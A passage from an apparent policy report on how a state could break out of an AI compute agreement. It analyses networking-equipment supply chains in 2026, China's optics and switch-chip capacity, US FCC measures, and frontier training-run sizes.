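For a few large sites with η₀ = 0.7, this gives 0.72 when f is 0.1 and 0.79 when f is 0.5. For hundreds of small sites with η₀ = 0.4, the same values of f give 0.42 and 0.55. RL helps, but pretraining still causes most of the loss.

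### Many small sites and one mid-sized cluster

RL should help most in a country whose chips are mainly in small rooms. Suppose a state has 300 rooms with 500 H100s each and one cluster of 20,000 that serves as the trainer. The rooms are useful for RL only as long as the trainer can keep up with their rollouts.

| Rollout chips per trainer chip | Basis | Rollout chips in use | Share of all 170,000 chips in use | RL speed compared with the cluster alone |
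|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Cassano's ideal | 6,700 | 16% | 1.3 times |
| 2 | Conventional split | 40,000 | 35% | 3 times |
| 4.5 | INTELLECT-2 | 90,000 | 65% | 5.5 times |

(The INTELLECT-2 ratio compares operations. The ratio of chips would be higher if the rollout chips were less busy.)

Even in the last row, 60,000 chips have no rollouts to generate. The state could give them harder tasks, with more attempts at each, but the extra rollouts would probably bring diminishing returns. It could also run several trainers and combine their changes with low-communication training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proposes a way to compress what the trainers exchange.

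China's larger sites would face the same limit. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a trainer of 81,000 chips could use about 365,000 rollout chips. Using all 1.8 million chips in mainland China would require a trainer of about 330,000 chips, which would have to span at least four sites the size of Horinger, connected by good fibre.

Pretraining is a bigger obstacle for the state with small rooms. At 50% utilisation, its 20,000-chip cluster could match GPT-4's training compute in 24 days, but a run a hundred times larger would take more than six years. Adding the chips in the small rooms through low-communication training, at an efficiency of 0.25 to 0.65, would cut that to between one and three years.

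The state could avoid most of this by starting from an existing model, as Cursor did. If Cursor's 85% figure is right, it used more than five times as much computation to improve Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had used to create it. But Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch on Colossus 2, with ten times the total computation, which suggests it expects more from a new base than from further work on the old one. A state that started from a published model might also find, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B, that earlier RL had already made the easiest improvements.

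## Supply and lead times for switches, transceivers and fibre

The earlier estimates of how long it takes to build a fabric or link sites assume the equipment is already on hand. In late 2026, a commercial buyer could wait more than a year for delivery. How much of that wait a government could avoid depends on which parts are scarce and why.

### What a transceiver is made of

An 800 Gbit/s transceiver for use inside a data centre is about as long as a finger and plugs into a switch or a network card.

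1. A signal processor (a small chip) takes the electrical signals from the switch, cleans them up and divides the data into lanes, typically eight of 100 Gbit/s.
2. A laser produces steady light.
3. A modulator varies the brightness of the light to encode each lane's data.
4. Tiny lenses guide the light into the fibre.
5. At the far end, a photodiode turns the light back into current, and that module's processor recovers the data.

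**The laser** is the scarcest part. Some makers use one electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) per lane, each combining a laser and a modulator on an indium phosphide chip. Others use silicon modulators and feed several of them from one indium phosphide laser. Both designs need indium phosphide. 许 explains in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告* that silicon can guide, split and modulate light but can't efficiently produce it.

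Laser factories also get few chips from each wafer because they mostly use indium phosphide wafers 2 to 4 inches across. Silicon factories use 12-inch wafers, which have 9 to 36 times the area. The industry is moving to 4-inch and 6-inch indium phosphide wafers, according to *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset* (Han, 2026).

The American company Lumentum is the leading supplier of these lasers. Demand exceeded its capacity by roughly 30% in 2025, and it had to ration supply to customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). By July 2026 it was running five indium phosphide factories and still shipping over 30% less than customers wanted. Another factory should open in early 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Lumentum Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

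Lumentum's chief executive has predicted that the shortage will become worse than the one in memory chips. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because scarcity lets Lumentum raise prices. But Nvidia, a buyer, has acted on the same view by investing $2 billion each in Lumentum and its rival Coherent, which together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity (James, 2026, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*).

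The blank wafers are scarce too. China has restricted exports of indium phosphide (InP) since February 2025, which has delayed licences and raised prices, according to *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026). China had eased some of the controls by August 2026, but Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, still found a severe shortage. Coherent has agreed to pay the wafer maker AXT $22.3 million in advance to reserve three years of capacity, according to *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026).

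Long-distance links need two other kinds of laser. Coherent modules use lasers with a very pure and stable wavelength, and amplifiers along the route use pump lasers, which supply the energy to strengthen the signal. Lumentum's shipments of lasers for coherent modules more than doubled in a year, and its pump-laser shipments rose by 80%. Its chief executive still called both "effectively sold out for the foreseeable future", Semiconductor Today reports. The company plans to quadruple its pump-laser shipments over the next several quarters, according to 鲍 in *Lumentum电话会*.

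**Signal processors** come from very few companies. Broadcom and Marvell design most of the processors for short-range modules, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes them in factories that also produce AI chips. Coherent modules need more powerful processors to correct the distortion on long links. China has a nearly complete supply chain for transceivers but still depends on American designers for signal processors, according to Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*.

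**Assembly and testing** are the last stage. Workers and machines mount the parts on a finely printed circuit board, which is also in short supply, align the lenses, and test each module at full speed. One transceiver maker, which has three production lines, told Nikkei Asia that a single client's forecast orders to 2028 would fill about 20 new ones.

Testing alone could delay a rushed order. If each transceiver took ten minutes to test, a station running day and night would test 4,320 in 30 days. Testing the 393,216 transceivers in a large fabric in that time would take about 91 stations.

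### Switch chips

A switch is mostly one large chip, plus a circuit board, power supplies, fans and a small computer to manage it. Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell design nearly all the fastest switch chips and rely mainly on TSMC to make them. Switch chips therefore compete with AI chips for manufacturing capacity.

Switch chips need little advanced foundry capacity, though. The networks described earlier use between 23 and 78 switches per 1,000 accelerators. A top switch chip takes up roughly as much silicon as an H100, so the switches for a cluster need about 2–8% as much wafer area as its accelerators. A government that controlled an advanced foundry could easily make room for them. However, processing an advanced wafer takes around three months, and packaging, testing and building the switch add more time.

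There is less evidence on switch supply than on optics. *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) reported shortages of all kinds of equipment in August, with no relief expected in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* links the supply problems of dense switches to shortages of optical parts. It also reports that revenue at Arista, a large switch maker, rose by about 38% in a year, so plenty of switches are still reaching customers. Extreme Networks, which mainly serves offices and campuses, advertises in *When Demand Accelerates, Supply Becomes a Competitive Advantage* that it has secured supply well into its 2028 fiscal year. For a state building a fabric quickly, transceivers are probably harder to get than switches.

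### Fibre cable

Factories draw fibre from a preform, a thick glass rod that already has the fibre's layered structure. Drawing is fast, but adding preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. An executive at the fibre maker STL estimates that AI data centres need about 36 times as much fibre as ordinary server racks. Makers have therefore moved production from standard telecom fibre to a type that tolerates tighter bends, and telecom fibre has become scarce as well.

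A manager at a leading fibre supplier told Nikkei Asia that data-centre customers had reserved all its capacity and that it could accept no more orders. Corning plans to expand its American capacity tenfold, and Fujikura of Japan plans to triple its own. DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026) reports that Chinese makers are adding preform capacity and that companies from other industries are entering the market.

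A breakout would need very little fibre if the long-distance cables were already in the ground. Connecting each of 22 sites to the nearest cable with a 20-kilometre spur of 144 strands would take about 63,000 kilometres of fibre. The world's factories draw roughly 500 million kilometres a year, so they produce that much in a little over an hour. Bend-tolerant fibre would also work, since it is compatible with the standard type. A government would therefore only need to claim a few hundred kilometres of finished cable from carriers' depots or construction sites.

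### Delivery times and prices in late 2026

The clearest figures on waiting times come from the network operator RETN, which published the white paper *AI, Connected* on 9 November 2026. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that orders for optical networking equipment once took about three months but now generally take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 or longer. Prices have risen by about half since the start of the year. RETN also estimates that fibre on the spot market (bought without a long-term contract) could cost on average from 2.8 times to more than five times as much in 2026 as in 2025. It expects shortages until at least 2028.

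RETN blames AI demand, but also shortages of materials and skilled labour, energy limits, geopolitics and freight problems, according to CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026). RETN admits that many operators made their position worse by postponing upgrades to save money, and now have to buy at the worst time. The figures come from one operator, which sells connections to the customers it is urging to plan early. RETN is also a much smaller buyer than the big cloud companies, which probably wait less.

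Still, other evidence supports them. Spending on optical equipment for links between data centres grew by 40% in 2025 and should grow by another 40% in 2026, nearly doubling in two years, according to *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates* (Tomás, 2026). IEEE ComSoc, which reported delivery dates stretching into 2028, warns that telecom operators may get smaller allocations of new coherent equipment because cloud companies sign multi-year contracts first.

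Many suppliers have committed their output years ahead:

- Lumentum has allocated all its EML capacity to the end of 2027, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Most of its pump-laser contracts last three years and oblige customers to pay even if they don't take the goods, as a later StatementDog transcript shows.
- Applied Optoelectronics, a small American maker, will supply one unnamed customer with at least $1.5 billion of 800 Gbit/s transceivers between December 2026 and December 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*.
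- Ciena, a leading maker of long-distance optical equipment, has secured certain key components through 2029 and is raising some of its prices, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s biggest problem is keeping up with the demand*.

Lumentum said in a filing to the US securities regulator at the start of November that its optical component capacity was effectively sold out (24/7 Wall St., *Lumentum Q1 2027*, 2026). Late that month, Uko wrote that indium phosphide was still tightly constrained (*Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, 2026).

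### Would co-packaged optics ease the shortage?

Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the parts that convert between electrical signals and light in the same package as the switch chip, instead of in a module plugged into the front of the switch. The electrical signals travel millimetres rather than tens of centimetres and are less distorted, so most designs don't need the transceiver's signal processor. CPO should therefore reduce demand for those processors and for the assembly of pluggable modules.

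CPO still needs lasers. Designers usually place them in a separate unit, where each laser feeds several channels, so it has to be more powerful and is harder to make. Nvidia says its CPO switches use a quarter as many lasers per port as comparable pluggable designs. Quadrupling the number of ports cancels that saving, and one of Nvidia's switches already has 512 ports at 800 Gbit/s, eight times as many as the 51.2 Tbit/s switches described earlier. CPO also makes packaging and testing more difficult. Overall, it moves much of the shortage from processors and module assembly to high-power lasers and advanced packaging.

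Co-packaged optics (CPO) will make little difference to supply before 2028. Lumentum expects demand for its most powerful CPO lasers to start rising sharply in the second half of 2027, and its leading customer to deploy them widely in 2028. Bank of America puts CPO revenue at $100 million in 2026, while the research company TrendForce expects AI transceiver sales of $26 billion.

In a breakout, CPO equipment would also be less flexible. Technicians can move a pluggable module from one switch to another, but they would have to move a CPO switch as a whole. A transceiver executive told Nikkei Asia that if one optical engine fails, the entire package may be beyond repair.

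### What a government could get faster

A commercial buyer's wait has two parts:

wait = backlog ÷ rate of output + time to make and deliver one order.

Ciena entered its 2026 fiscal year with a backlog of about $5 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar*. Its revenue the previous year was about $4.8 billion, so a new order would have had roughly a year's work ahead of it, though the true wait varied because some of the backlog was for services or later delivery. RETN's figures are consistent with this. If an order took three months before the boom and takes 12 to 15 now, 9 to 12 months of the wait is queueing.

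A government can make companies it controls fill its orders first. Lumentum's 30% shortfall would still leave enough lasers for a buyer with absolute priority. But a government can't force foreign suppliers to give it priority, and they would probably stop deliveries to a state that had openly broken an agreement. That state would then have to rely on what was already in the country.

**Seizing stock** is the quickest option. Sold-out manufacturers have few finished goods, but data-centre builders hold equipment for unfinished sites. At an assumed average price of $700, TrendForce's figure of $26 billion a year would buy about 3.1 million transceivers a month. A country that bought a tenth of them and kept one month's purchases in warehouses would hold about 310,000, nearly 80% of what a 65,536-chip fabric needs if every link is optical.

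**Redirecting factories** could bring in as much again every month for a country that makes a tenth of the world's supply. The factories would make the modules on existing lines, without designing anything new. Output would fall once they ran out of imported parts, probably signal processors first.

**Telecom networks** are the best source of equipment for links between sites. A backbone with 200 routes and 20 working channels on each would contain at least 8,000 coherent modules, compared with the 2,816 needed to equip one fibre pair around the 22-site ring. Reassigning these channels would usually be better than moving the modules. RETN says customers who once accepted two separate routes now expect four or more, so carriers could give up backup routes first, and the public might not notice until a cable broke.

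Much of this equipment is old, partly because operators postponed upgrades. IEEE ComSoc notes that South Korea's KT, for example, offered at most about 100 Gbit/s per line until recently. Sixty-four channels at that speed carry 6.4 Tbit/s. If the sites in the 22-site run exchanged gradients at every step and waited for each exchange, that bandwidth would give the run an efficiency factor of only about 0.38. Low-communication training would need only one such channel per link, or as few as 44 modules in total, so a shortage of coherent equipment would be unlikely to prevent it.

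For a site without fibre, an optical beam through open air could cover the last few kilometres. Taara specifies 20 Gbit/s each way for one of its units, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Taara Demonstrates 14-km Free-Space Optical Link with AT&T and Nokia*. Two such links in parallel would meet the 25 Gbit/s that low-communication training needs with 4-bit updates. Fog would sometimes interrupt the beam, but this kind of training tolerates missed exchanges.

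**Other data centres** can supply the short-range transceivers and large switches that telecom networks mostly lack. If a state left 100 rooms of 512 GPUs out of its run, their two-tier fabrics would yield about 2,400 switches and 205,000 transceivers, roughly half of what a 60,000-chip site needs for a three-tier network. It could also take equipment from ordinary cloud data centres, but this would shut down some of their services. If each transceiver takes five minutes to remove, clean and check, 300 technicians working eight hours a day could collect 393,216 of them in two weeks. The collected equipment would vary in speed and make, and each link would run only as fast as its slower end.

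The table gives rough estimates for a state that has the parts somewhere on its territory.

| Equipment | Commercial position in late 2026 | Fastest emergency source | Time to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range transceivers | Many makers booked years ahead | Warehouses and other data centres | 2–6 weeks |
| Switches | Shortages, but rising sales | Other data centres | 2–6 weeks |
| Coherent modules | 12–15 months, sometimes longer | Carriers' working channels | Days in place, weeks if moved |
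| Amplifiers for unlit fibre | 12–15 months, sometimes longer | Spares and little-used routes | 1–3 months |
| Fibre for short spurs | Little available without a contract | Depots and construction sites | 1–3 weeks |

Amplifiers are the hardest item to collect because removing a working one cuts off its route. A 10,000-kilometre ring with a hut every 80 kilometres needs about 250 amplifiers for each additional fibre pair, or twice that if each wavelength band has its own. A state that wanted four pairs per link for synchronous training might therefore have to wait for new amplifiers, while a state that used only existing channels would need no additional ones.

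Even with emergency measures, a country without an advanced foundry cannot quickly start making signal processors or switch chips, and no country can quickly build new laser factories. But a breakout is a single, short project, so a state can manage without a working supply chain if there is enough existing equipment for it to take. Once the state has installed the network, it needs only spares. If 2% of transceivers failed each year, about 600 of the 393,216 would fail during a four-week run.

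If an agreement's compute cap stopped companies from building large clusters, orders for transceivers would fall just as capacity planned during the boom came into use, including Lumentum's new factory in 2028. Waiting times might return to about three months, and unsold equipment could pile up in warehouses. The shortages of late 2026 would therefore slow a breakout most in the agreement's first year or two.

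## China's capacity to make its own network equipment

Chinese companies assemble most of the world's optical transceivers, but they buy many of their lasers and nearly all their fastest signal processors abroad. In a breakout, they could keep making transceivers only until their stocks of these parts ran out, unless Chinese suppliers could provide replacements.

### Who makes the world's transceivers

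The largest maker of data-centre optics is Zhongji Innolight, based in Shandong province. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, puts Innolight's revenue from these products at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of a world market of $7.7 billion. Eoptolink, based in Chengdu, came second with $1.1 billion (14%). Together with HG Genuine of Wuhan, the two companies hold 51% of the market, and all Chinese suppliers combined hold roughly 60%. Innolight has kept growing since, with total revenue of 27.8 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) in the third quarter, 2.7 times the figure a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026).

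Published estimates of China's share of the optical module industry range from 56% to two-thirds, mostly because they count different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives Chinese firms nearly two-thirds of the units sold in 2025 but only about 60% of the revenue, so the average Chinese module sold for about three-quarters as much as the average foreign one. The 56% in TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) is a share of contract manufacturing capacity, which is what factories could make rather than what they sold.

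Estimates for single companies also differ by date. Counterpoint gives Innolight 27% of 2025 market revenue, ahead of the American company Coherent at 17%, with Eoptolink third. Cignal AI put Innolight's share at 25% in early 2025 and 34% in early 2026, so its estimates largely agree with Counterpoint's. Innolight is strongest in the fastest products. It had over 40% of the market for 800 Gbit/s modules in 2025 and an estimated 50–70% for 1.6 Tbit/s modules, according to Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026).

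### Where the modules go, and where the factories are

Counterpoint Research estimates that the leading Chinese module makers earn over 90% of their 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s revenue abroad, mainly from American cloud companies. It says this is because American export controls on AI chips have kept Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters, which need only 100 or 400 Gbit/s modules. TrendForce attributes 46% of the world's module manufacturing capacity to three exporters: Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group. That is about four-fifths of the capacity it attributes to Chinese companies.

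These shares are based on company nationality, and some of the production is outside China. US tariffs pushed many Chinese suppliers to set up production elsewhere, according to LightCounting's *Chinese transceiver vendors dominated the market in 2023* (2024). Innolight and Eoptolink now have high-volume lines in Thailand, where they often do the final assembly and testing for American orders. Cignal AI reports that Chinese companies have also been expanding in Indonesia. None of these sources gives the share of output made abroad. In a breakout, the host governments could stop shipments, so Beijing could rely only on factories in China.

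That share may change quickly. Innolight plans to add capacity for about 50 million high-end modules a year within three years, according to LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* (2026). The company shipped 21.1 million modules of all speeds in 2025 (Bamboo Works, 2026). The planned expansion is global, so its effect on China's own capacity depends on where Innolight builds.

### Lasers and indium phosphide

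China has plenty of assembly lines for modules but too few of the most advanced chips to put in them. Cignal AI considers assembly and testing the hardest part to expand for Western companies trying to replace Chinese modules. The table shows roughly how far Chinese suppliers had got by 2025.

| Part | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Best Chinese grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers with built-in modulators (EMLs) | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric | Yuanjie, Accelink | 100 Gbit/s per lane |
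| Steady lasers for silicon modulators | Lumentum, Coherent | Yuanjie and others | Good enough for 800 Gbit/s modules |
| Short-range signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell | Huawei, several start-ups | 400 Gbit/s, with 800 in development |
| Coherent signal processors | Marvell, Cisco, Ciena, Nokia | Huawei | 800 Gbit/s |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT | Yunnan Germanium and others | 4-inch, with 6-inch in development |
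| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco, Marvell | Huawei, ZTE, Centec | 25.6 Tbit/s |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC | 7-nanometre class, some 5-nanometre |

Chinese EMLs are fast enough for 800 Gbit/s modules, but most 1.6 Tbit/s modules need 200 Gbit/s lanes. Volume and reliability are bigger problems than speed. High-end lasers still come mostly from outside China, and China's self-sufficiency in advanced optical parts remains low, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026).

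Silicon modulators let China avoid much of this problem, because the steady lasers that supply their light are easier to make than EMLs. One Chinese company says it can make 10 million of these lasers, presumably per year. At two to four lasers per module, that would be enough for 2.5 to 5 million 800 Gbit/s modules.

Other countries depend on China for indium phosphide. China refines roughly 70% of the world's indium, according to the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban* (2026). The American company AXT makes its indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, so the Chinese government could take the wafers in a breakout. Raw material would therefore not limit Chinese laser makers. They would have more trouble growing the thin, light-producing crystal layers on each wafer, because they do much of this with German and American machines. Machines already in China would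 keep working for a while without the manufacturers' help.

### Signal processors

Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fast signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, so these are the parts an American embargo could most easily stop. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, has its own processors, and several Chinese start-ups sell slower ones. There is little public evidence that any of them could supply millions of 800 Gbit/s parts.

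A module can also do without the processor if the switch or accelerator chip cleans up the electrical signal itself, a design called linear pluggable optics (LPO). An LPO module contains only simple analogue electronics, lasers, modulators and photodiodes. It uses less power but tolerates less distortion, so engineers have to match it closely to the chip it plugs into. A factory therefore could not just leave the processor out of an existing design and ship the module to any data centre.

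China is better placed to make the coherent modules that link cities. Its carriers built their 400 Gbit/s backbones largely with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Huawei has designed its own coherent processors for years. Four Western companies dominate world sales of pluggable coherent modules, and Cignal AI notes that they make them outside China. But the equipment already in service would probably be enough for a breakout.

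### Switch chips and the companies that use them

Four of the best-known Chinese switch makers are Huawei, H3C, Ruijie and ZTE. They differ greatly in how much they depend on foreign chips.

- Huawei designs chips for its own switches. The ones in its large AI systems have 48 ports of 224 Gbit/s, about 10.8 Tbit/s in total, a fifth of the capacity of the 51.2 Tbit/s chips that American companies use.
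- ZTE also designs some of its own, including a chip called Lingyun that joins accelerators within a large server system.
- H3C and Ruijie, which sell many switches to Chinese cloud companies, have built their fastest models mainly around Broadcom's chips.

Centec, in Suzhou, is the main Chinese company that sells switch chips to other manufacturers. Its Arctic family reaches 25.6 Tbit/s, and customers were testing samples by 2024. In 2020 Centec had only 1.6% of China's market for Ethernet switch chips sold to outside buyers, while Broadcom had 62%. The United States has restricted exports to Centec since 2023.

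A state can build a large network with slower switch chips, but it needs more switches. Suppose each accelerator needs 400 Gbit/s, the speed of an H100's network card, and the network has three tiers.

| Switch chip | Ports used | Parallel planes | Switches per 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tbit/s | 128 at 400 Gbit/s | 1 | 39 |
| 25.6 Tbit/s | 64 at 400 Gbit/s | 1 | 78 |
| 12.8 Tbit/s | 64 at 200 Gbit/s | 2 | 156 |

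Halving the chip's speed doubles the number of switches. With Centec's best chip, a 65,536-accelerator fabric would need 5,120 switches, the same number as the 800 Gbit/s network described earlier, but would have half the bandwidth.

China has the foundry capacity to make the chips for 5,120 switches. SMIC, its largest foundry, has produced 7-nanometre-class chips since about 2022, and Broadcom's own first 25.6 Tbit/s switch chip used TSMC's 7-nanometre process. A wafer holds roughly 80 chips the size of Broadcom's. If half of them worked, the switches would take about 130 wafers, and SMIC's advanced lines process at least 10,000 a month by most estimates. The first signal processors for 800 Gbit/s modules were also 7-nanometre parts, and they would take up little capacity because signal processors are far smaller than switch chips.

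Time is a greater obstacle, because SMIC can't manufacture a layout drawn for TSMC without changes. Adapting the layout usually takes a year or more, and processing the wafers then takes about three months. China could make its own switch chips quickly only if a company had finished a design for SMIC before the breakout. Huawei has had to design chips for SMIC for its own products, because American rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020.

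### How Huawei uses optical links to make up for weaker chips

Each Huawei accelerator is much slower than Nvidia's best, so the company joins more of them in one scale-up network. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each performs about a third as many operations per second as a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips, so it is about 1.7 times as fast as the rack. It also uses roughly four times as much electricity.

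Nvidia can wire its 72 GPUs together with copper because they sit in one rack. Huawei's 384 chips fill a row of racks, and copper can't carry such fast signals that far. SemiAnalysis counted the optical modules in 2025:

1. Each chip has seven 400 Gbit/s links to the scale-up switches, and each link needs a module at both ends. That makes 384 × 7 × 2 = 5,376.
2. The ordinary network between pods adds four modules per chip, or 1,536.
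3. The total is 6,912 modules, or 18 per chip.

A chip in a fully optical three-tier fabric accounts for six optical modules. SemiAnalysis identified Huawei's modules as linear pluggable optics (LPO), which omit the signal processors that China finds hardest to replace. Huawei can omit them because it designs the chips at both ends of the link.

Optical pods greatly increase China's own demand for optical modules. If Huawei put a million chips a year into systems like this one, it would need 18 million modules, only slightly fewer than Innolight, the world's largest maker, shipped in 2025. Huawei scheduled its next, larger design, the Atlas 950, for the end of 2026. It joins 8,192 chips, each able to send about 8 Tbit/s. If all that traffic went over 800 Gbit/s optical links to one layer of switches, a single pod would need about 164,000 modules. The true number may be much lower, because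 Huawei can use copper within each cabinet.

Using so many modules also makes faults frequent. A site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, built entirely from CloudMatrix systems, would contain nearly 1.9 million modules. At a failure rate of 2% a year, about 100 would fail every day and need replacing. Most of these faults would slow a run rather than stop it, because each chip has six other links.

The pods would mostly help a state attempting a breakout, because each one already connects hundreds of chips with a fast network. The state would only need to connect the pods to one another. But fewer of China's optical modules are free for other uses than the total stock suggests, because removing the modules from a pod would disable its chips.

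### The American measures of 2026

The US government has also been trying to reduce its own dependence on Chinese optics. Its main tool is the Covered List, on which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, places equipment that security agencies consider too risky. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and listed equipment can't get it. Previously authorised models stay legal, but any new version needs its own authorisation, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains.

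CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the FCC voted on 22 July 2026 to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed companies, including Huawei and ZTE. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025), the agency had asked for comments on such a rule for component parts. The vote had little effect on Innolight or Eoptolink because neither was on the list.

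In early August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials wanted the ban to take effect before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). They were worried about data theft and malware. Stanciuc's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) reports that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16%. Innolight responded that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

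Cignal AI doubted that the ban would last. It argued that a transceiver only converts signals and has no outside management connection of its own, and that other suppliers would need years to replace Chinese production. Counterpoint thinks Western makers could not take over that volume within 12 to 24 months.

No ban on Chinese transceivers as a class appears to have taken effect by early December. In September, several news outlets reported that Chinese transceivers had escaped the new rules (e.g. Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*), but those reports concerned the rule on components, not the proposed import ban. The FCC was still considering the ban on 10 November, while Microsoft and an industry group lobbied against it, according to *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* (Tom's Hardware).

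The reach of a ban would depend on its wording. Innolight's Thai factories would escape a ban on transceivers made in China, but not one that named the company. The FCC's recent listings of drones, routers, power inverters and robots cover all "foreign-produced" equipment, which broadly means anything made outside the United States or with too many foreign components. If the FCC treated transceivers the same way, many non-Chinese suppliers would need exemptions too.

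An import ban could make a Chinese breakout slightly easier. American cloud companies provide over 60% of Innolight's business, so losing their orders for new models would leave its factories with spare capacity. Chinese data centres could then buy more modules, so more would be in the country when a breakout began. Keeping Broadcom's and Marvell's processors out of Chinese factories would require a separate export control. Beijing could respond to that control by withholding indium phosphide or the rare earths used in optical isolators, which keep reflected light out of a laser.

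### What China could divert to its own clusters

If China stopped all exports of transceivers and sent them to its own data centres, revenue would be a better starting point for estimating the added capacity than the number of modules, because many are slow and cheap. Innolight shipped 9 million modules in the first quarter of 2026 at an average of about $320 each by Bamboo Works' figures.

1. Chinese companies had about 60% of a $7.7 billion quarterly market, or roughly $1.5 billion a month.
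2. At the $700 per 800 Gbit/s module assumed earlier, that is equivalent to 2.2 million modules a month.
3. If half of the production is in mainland China (an assumption), Beijing could claim 1.1 million a month.
4. At six modules per accelerator, a month's output could equip new fabrics for about 180,000 accelerators.

This figure could be too low for late 2026, since Innolight's revenue grew by 42% between the first and third quarters. Chinese clusters often need only 400 Gbit/s per chip, and technicians can usually split an 800 Gbit/s module between two such links, so the same modules might serve nearly twice as many chips. However, some exported modules are built to one customer's special design and may not work in Chinese equipment.

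Without foreign deliveries, the factories could keep up this rate only until their stocks of parts ran out. Xinhua reports that Chinese makers have cut delivery times from 12 weeks to eight or fewer, which suggests they keep at least several weeks of parts on hand. Two months of parts would yield 2.2 million modules, enough for about 370,000 accelerators. After that, one Chinese maker's output of 10 million steady lasers a year would support 210,000 to 420,000 modules a month, enough for 35,000 to 70,000 accelerators. Those modules would also need either Chinese signal processors or LPO designs.

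Many of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in mainland China already have a training fabric. If each counts as one accelerator and a fifth lack a fabric, those 360,000 chips would need 2.2 million modules, which two months of diverted production could supply. If all 1.8 million lacked one, they would need about 11 million modules, far more than China could divert in a few months.

Connecting the same AI chips would take 14,000 switches built with 51.2 Tbit/s chips, or 28,000 built with Centec's fastest. China has no comparable switch exports to divert, so it would have to take most of the switches from ordinary cloud data centres, many of which run on Broadcom's chips. China could therefore run short of switches before it runs short of transceivers.

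## How much breakout time a state would lose

The idea that scattering a state's chips protects an agreement rests on four premises:

1. A frontier run needs more chips than any one site holds.
2. Those chips must exchange data constantly.
3. The sites have no links fast enough for this.
4. The state could not get such links quickly.

If all four were true, a state could train no faster than its largest site could alone. But if even one is false, the state can pool its chips, and we need to estimate how many days the networking limits would add to the training run.

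### How large is a frontier run?

The first premise depends on the size of the run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, which Epoch AI had previously listed as the largest known run.

Some leading models take much less compute to train. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The figure accompanied Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Commenting on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. He guesses that Anthropic's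 next big pretraining run, due in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

A target of 10^27 FLOP is therefore reasonable for a state that wants to match the largest known model of late 2026. A state that would settle for something like a typical Claude model could aim for 10^26 FLOP.

In the United States, the first premise is false for either target. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a single site in Texas, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). In December 2025, Lee projected that Microsoft's Wisconsin site would be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027 (*Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At that rate, the site would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about six days.

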